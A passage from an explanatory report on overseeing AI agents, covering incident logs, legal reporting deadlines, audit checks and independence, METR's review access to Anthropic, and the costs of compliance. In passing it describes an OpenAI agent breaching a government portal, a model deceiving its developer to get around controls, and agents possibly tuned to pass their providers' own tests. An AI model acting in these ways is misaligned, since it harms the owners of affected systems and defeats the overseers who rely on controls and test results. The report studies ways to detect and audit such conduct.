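In the Medicare case, Services Australia could have used an identifier to learn whose agent was in the portal, but only if someone had looked. The portal offered public data to anonymous users, and nobody at the agency noticed anything unusual. Once OpenAI had found the incident, it knew whose agent was responsible and whose server was affected, so better identification could not have shortened the 29-day period that followed.

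Without logs, OpenAI could not have found the Medicare incident in August, and the two companies could not have matched their evidence on 20 July. But the logs did not help during the first 55 days of the Medicare case, because no one was reviewing them for this kind of behaviour.

### Having logs and reviewing them

Searching for incidents after the fact can be expensive. In the autumn, OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated processors and spending more than $500,000 a day to search around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, Information Age reports. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

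The refund agent's provider has far less to search, but it also can't read everything. Suppose an employee reads 200 randomly chosen tasks a month. The 112 wrong courier bookings make up 0.28% of the month's 40,000 tasks, so the probability that her sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0028)²⁰⁰ ≈ 43%

She would probably miss the problem. An automatic rule that flags every booking for goods the customer may keep would find all 112, and could do so within minutes of the first. But a rule works only for a problem that somebody has thought of, so the random sample is still useful for unexpected ones. After each incident, the provider should add a rule for the pattern it found and run that rule over the old logs.

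An alert also needs a default response. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) describes the procedure OpenAI had adopted by September. Automated alerts page researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the alert of 27 June would probably have led to a pause, because the activity was real. The refund agent handles about 28 tasks in half an hour, so the same rule would keep most losses small.

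A company may also refuse to share its logs with outsiders. Constantin reports that OpenAI declined to give two members of the US House of Representatives the logs of the July breach. It did let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research independently review the models' behaviour. Such a review can test a company's account of an incident, but the company decides whether to allow it unless an authority can demand the records.

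### Deadlines for reporting to authorities

Article 73 of the AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Harm to third parties counts as well as harm to customers.

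The provider must report the incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred, once it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. According to AI CERTs, a training company, the deadline is two days after the provider learns of a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious incidents. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

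The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in 2025, when it expected the reporting duty to apply from August 2026. Lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk rules, so the duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. From then on, the recruitment agent's provider might have to report within fifteen days of learning that the agent had unlawfully rejected older applicants. The refund agent's provider would have no such duty.

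Article 55 already requires makers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines for its signatories, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. According to Ezell and colleagues, a draft of the code also required a root cause analysis, but the EU had not described how to carry one out.

California's law on frontier models requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will set a limit of 72 hours. Both laws focus on extreme harm.

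| Rule | Deadline | Status | Does it cover harm to third parties during testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice from December 2027 | Yes for trials of Annex III systems in real-world conditions; generally no for laboratory tests before release |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay; fixed limits in the voluntary code | Law since August 2025 | Disputed for tests before release |
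| California | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Law since January 2026 | Only if the incident meets the high threshold |
| New York | 72 hours | Law from January 2027 | Similar to California |

California's threshold would exclude most incidents like the Medicare one. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the portal breach caused neither. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face case might qualify, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception, but a lawyer could also argue that it doesn't.

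These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or establishes certain facts about it, so none of them would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach. They could have shortened the delay between the discovery and OpenAI's email. A 72-hour limit counted from 12 August would have expired on 15 August, and a 15-day limit on 27 August, two weeks before the email. But the reports would have gone to an authority, and none of the four rules requires the company to tell the owner of the affected system. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome it. To help an agency like Services Australia, such a law should require companies to notify the affected organisation as well as the government.

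The GDPR sets the one firm deadline that the refund agent's provider has to prepare for. If a prompt injection made the agent send customers' complaints to a stranger, the provider would have to tell the retailer about the leak without undue delay. The retailer would have 72 hours after learning of the leak to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. It would also have to tell the customers if the risk to them was high.

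The 112 wrong courier bookings would not normally trigger these duties. The provider could fill this gap by promising publicly, on its look-up page for website owners, that once it finds a plausible link between its agent and a harm, it will warn those harmed within 24 hours.

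## Judging whether a provider has met its duties

A regulator, customer or auditor checking whether the small company has met its duties learns more by asking for things the company can deliver only if it has done the required work. If asked only about its duties, the company will probably provide a risk assessment, a test report, a description of its signing keys and a policy on logs. A careless company can write all of these in a week, and they don't show that the agent paying refunds today is the one it tested.

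### Rerunning a sample of the tests

The checker first asks the retailer which version numbers appear in this week's log. The provider must then supply a test copy of exactly that configuration, with a simulated payment interface. The checker randomly picks 300 of the 7,750 customer cases in the release test, runs them, and compares each payment with what the retailer's staff say was due.

The release rule allowed wrong refunds in up to 0.1% of cases. At that rate, a sample of 300 cases would contain two or more errors only about 4% of the time, so two errors strongly suggest that the agent's error rate is higher than the one in the test report. The sample would contain at least one error about 26% of the time, so a larger sample is needed if only one error is found.

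An agent that fails 1% of cases would still have a 5% chance of passing. But a clean result does show that the provider can reproduce its own test, which a company that invented its report can't do. The checker should add 100 cases that the provider has never seen. If the agent does much worse on those, the provider may have tuned the agent to its own test.

### Verifying a live booking

The checker shouldn't tell the provider about this check in advance. With the retailer's consent, she buys a kettle through an ordinary customer account, complains that it is the wrong colour and asks for it to be collected. The courier firm gives her the request it received. She checks the request's signature against the provider's published keys and enters the booking on the look-up page for website owners.

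She also enters the booking with one character of the signature changed, because a page that confirmed everything would have passed the checks so far. The page should show that the changed signature is false. A call to the emergency number on a Saturday evening then shows whether someone who can stop the agent answers. The courier firm can do most of these checks without anyone's permission, since it already has the request.

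### Asking for a log that matches someone else's record

If the provider chooses sample tasks from its own log, the sample can't reveal tasks it failed to log. The checker should therefore start from the courier firm's bookings or the payment company's statement. She picks 30 bookings from the past year at random, gives the provider only their dates and booking numbers, and times its response. For each booking, the provider should return the events of the task, the versions in force, and the proof that links them to a root it sent out at the time.

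If 10% of bookings have no log, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one unlogged booking. If only 1% have no log, the chance falls to 26%. For payments, software can compare the whole statement with the log and find every payment missing from the log.

A provider with searchable logs needs less than an hour to answer, so one working day is a generous limit. One that takes three weeks may be reconstructing events from emails and memory, and it would be far too slow to stop a courier's drivers from setting out. A quick answer doesn't prove that the log is genuine, so the checker also needs the root. She should read the provider's deletion schedule first, because a missing screenshot of an eight-month-old booking isn't a failure if the provider deletes screenshots after 30 days.

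### Results for the refund agent

| Check | Pass | Partial pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 old cases on the released configuration | No wrong refunds | One wrong refund, and none in a larger second sample | Two or more wrong refunds, or the provider can't supply the configuration |
| A live courier booking | The signature is valid, and the look-up page confirms the booking and rejects the altered copy | The signature is valid, but the page is offline or nobody answers the phone | No valid signature, or the page confirms the altered copy |
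| Logs for 30 of the courier firm's bookings | All 30 within one working day, and all match the roots | All 30 match, but they take a week or lack the version of the refund policy | A booking without a log, or a log that doesn't match its root |

A provider that partly passes should get a deadline for repairs and a second check. If the provider fails, the retailer can narrow the agent's permissions, for example by having staff approve refunds, until the provider has fixed the problem. No law gives the retailer a right to these checks, so it needs to put them in the contract.

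### What the AI Agent Index found

Few buyers can check every product this way, so most rely on public information. The 2025 AI Agent Index measured how much of it exists. Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates, chose 30 agents and recorded 45 pieces of information about each, such as how the agent identifies itself and who has tested it. They used documentation, websites, papers and demos available by 31 December 2025, and ran no tests of their own. A second researcher reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only 23% replied, and four of the 30 made substantive comments.

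| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default for disclosing that they are AI | 21 |
| Published stable identifiers and address ranges that a website can check | 7 |
| Signed their requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| Disclosed no internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| Reported results on capability benchmarks | 9 |

Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these entries. The share of empty entries was 44% for chat assistants and 66% for business agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

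An empty field in the Index doesn't prove that a company did nothing. The Index uses "None found" when the researchers found no public information and "None" when they confirmed an absence. A company may show its test results only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, or publish them in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two that the Index covered.

A provider's documents also don't prove that its safeguards are running. Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in its August risk report. A reader of the company's earlier documents would have concluded that the safeguard was in place, but a few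 harmless test prompts sent through the contractors' channel could have revealed the gap.

The Index's figures are now eleven months old. The EU's transparency duties have applied since August 2026, so the number of agents without a documented disclosure may well have fallen. Staufer and colleagues accept corrections through the Index's website, so a figure for a particular product is worth checking there and against the product's current documentation before citing it. The Index is also skewed towards well-known products and large developers, so it provides little evidence about companies as small as the refund agent's provider.

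### How independent the checker is

Calling a checker independent usually means that it has no financial tie to the company. For AI agents, that leaves out two problems. The checker may use the same AI model as the agent and share its blind spots, and it may rely on records that the company could have changed. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose an audit protocol that grades all three aspects from 0 to 3:

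| Grade | Who controls the checker | What it shares with the agent | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model, instructions and tools | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | A different version of the model, but some of the same tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the provider pays | At most a cloud service | Signed logs whose roots an outsider holds |
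| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from hardware that proves which software produced them |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, so an audit by a regulator's own auditor would still get 0 if she used the agent's model to check the agent's own account of its work.

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the scale with an agent that matches invoices to orders. An internal audit team checks it with a second agent, which runs on the same model family and reads the provider's logs. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults, and that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first. The second agent then catches only 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. If the team reports 60% of what its agent catches, the audit brings to light

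0.6 × 9.9% ≈ 5.9%

of those faults. That figure covers hidden instructions and duplicate invoices. The audit would find no log entries that an operator had altered, because the logs can't reveal the change.

These percentages follow from assumptions and don't measure any real audit. Under other values that Ghanem and Al-Bander consider plausible, the 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The comparison between audits is more useful than any single figure. In the same model, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family finds 8.9% of the kind of fault it is worst at detecting. An internal team finds 51.6% if it uses other companies' models, a fixed program for matching invoices, and records from verified hardware. A company with a limited budget may therefore gain more by changing the checker's tools than by changing who employs the checker.

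The same example shows a weakness in the overall grade. The internal team gets a 1 because it belongs to the company, but it does better than an audit with a 2 in every column, which finds 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

Repeating a check by hand gets the top grade in that column because a person shares no AI component with the agent. This helps small companies. If each check takes a minute, one of the retailer's employees could check the 300 refunds in five hours.

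A log can be incomplete even if nobody has altered it. When a verification company applied the scheme to its own records of web pages, it had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, reading had stopped at exactly the same size limit. A fingerprint of part of a page is still valid, so checking it doesn't reveal that the rest is missing. The protocol therefore requires each important record to state whether the reading finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out. If the refund agent's log export stopped at 10,000 events, it would cover about 1% of a month.

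The protocol also requires a named person, not an AI system, to sign the conclusion. If anyone has measured the checker's performance, the report must include its rate of false alarms, because a checker could catch every wrong refund by flagging all refunds. A retailer can measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate by planting ten wrong refunds among the 300, then counting how many of the ten the checker flags and how many correct refunds it flags.

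### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that an outside check depends heavily on what the checker may see and publish. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and coarse to show much. METR still agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. A checker can therefore reject a company's argument but accept its conclusion, so its report should give a separate verdict on each.

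For their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report as evidence, which the protocol would class as company-controlled. They had taken on the review before Anthropic announced wider access for METR, and they expected future reviews to have different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

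The company can still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers learn that METR disagreed with the company on this point, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Redaction can matter much less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart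 from exceptions noted in the text.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR itself discloses the social ties and that it shares a building with some AI company staff. Its published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it doesn't merely approve what it sees. But the objection about revocable access is hard to answer. If the company can revoke a checker's access, the checker lacks the enforceable access that the protocol's top grade requires, which only a law or a binding contract can provide.

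Cotra (2026) raises a different doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks it is too early to talk about auditing while companies make no standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or disprove, and while there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. This is a serious problem for reviews of the most capable models. It affects the refund agent far less, because an outsider can test the claim "at most three wrong refunds in 7,750 cases" in an afternoon.

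The checker of a refund agent also needs much less access than METR has. She needs only a test copy of the released configuration, the transcripts of earlier tests and the logs of the tasks she selects. She doesn't need access to the model's inner workings. Her contract should let her publish her conclusions and state whether the provider withheld any information relevant to them.

### Certificates and insurance

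Certificates are common among agent providers, but most concern how a company manages security or data. In the Index, only five agents had no documented compliance standard, while 25 disclosed no internal safety results, so at least 20 apparently had a documented standard but no published safety results. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lists several certifications and a penetration test by an outside firm, but Staufer and colleagues found neither the test's method nor its results.

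ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, ISO/IEC 42006 covers the certifier's impartiality but not whether the certifier uses the same AI model as the company it audits, or whether the company could have altered its logs. New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools has the same gap. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can show that the small company has a procedure for approving new versions, but not that the current version pays the right refunds.

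The certifier's own software also deserves scrutiny. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the UK's audit regulator, which found that none of the six largest British audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which some providers carry out themselves and others must leave to an outside testing body. Providers of recruitment agents assess their own systems. From December 2027, an employer could therefore buy a recruitment agent that formally complies with the Act even though nobody outside the provider has examined it.

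Insurance is indirect evidence that a provider has met its duties, because a policy shows only that an insurer accepted the risk at a certain price, perhaps without examining the agent. It is much better evidence if the insurer appoints and pays its own auditor, and Ghanem and Al-Bander include insurers among the bodies that could earn the top grade for control. A retailer that relies on its provider's insurance should ask what the insurer examined and whether the policy covers an agent that makes the same mistake 267 times.

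### Cost and the burden on small providers

The three checks on the refund agent might take about 28 hours: 8 to set up the test copy, 7 to review 400 refunds by hand, 2 for the live booking, 5 to read 30 logs and 6 to write the report. At an assumed €100 an hour, they would cost €2,800. If all thirty retailers share one report and split the cost, each pays less than €100. Building the tests, the signing system and the logs will probably cost the provider far more, mostly for engineers' time.

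Much of this cost is the same for a company of any size. A yearly check for €2,800 costs 2.8% of the income of a provider that earns €100,000, and 0.03% of the income of one that earns €10 million. Critics can fairly conclude that such duties favour large companies. A large company can also employ people to write documents, so anyone who judges providers by counting documents gives it a second advantage. In the Index, the most thorough safety reporting came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft.

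Judging providers by results removes part of the second advantage. A five-person company with a two-page risk document can pass all three checks, even where a company with a 200-page framework fails them. Providers still need some paperwork, because the checker can't rerun a test that nobody wrote down. The AI Act lets small companies simplify their technical documentation for high-risk systems.

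The fixed cost is harder to remove. The usual proposal is to scale the duties by risk. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum of grade 1 in every column for low-risk systems and grade 2 for high-risk ones. For safety-critical systems, they would require grade 3 for control and evidence, and grade 2 for technology. They call these levels placeholders because no one has yet measured how many faults audits of each grade find in real agents.

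Scaling the duties by risk is fairer than exempting small companies altogether, because a small company's agent can do a lot of damage. Without a daily cap, the refund agent could pay out about €267,000 a day, whatever its provider earns. But if the duties depend on the provider's own estimate of risk, the provider has a reason to underestimate it. Regulators and customers should base the duties on facts that an outsider can confirm, such as the most money the agent can move in a day, whether anyone can reverse its actions, and how many outside companies it deals with.

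On that basis, an agent that only answers questions about opening hours might need only a yearly self-check. For the refund agent, someone outside the team that built it would need to run the three checks each year, and again after a change of model. Its provider could reduce these requirements by lowering the daily cap, which would also reduce the damage the agent could do.
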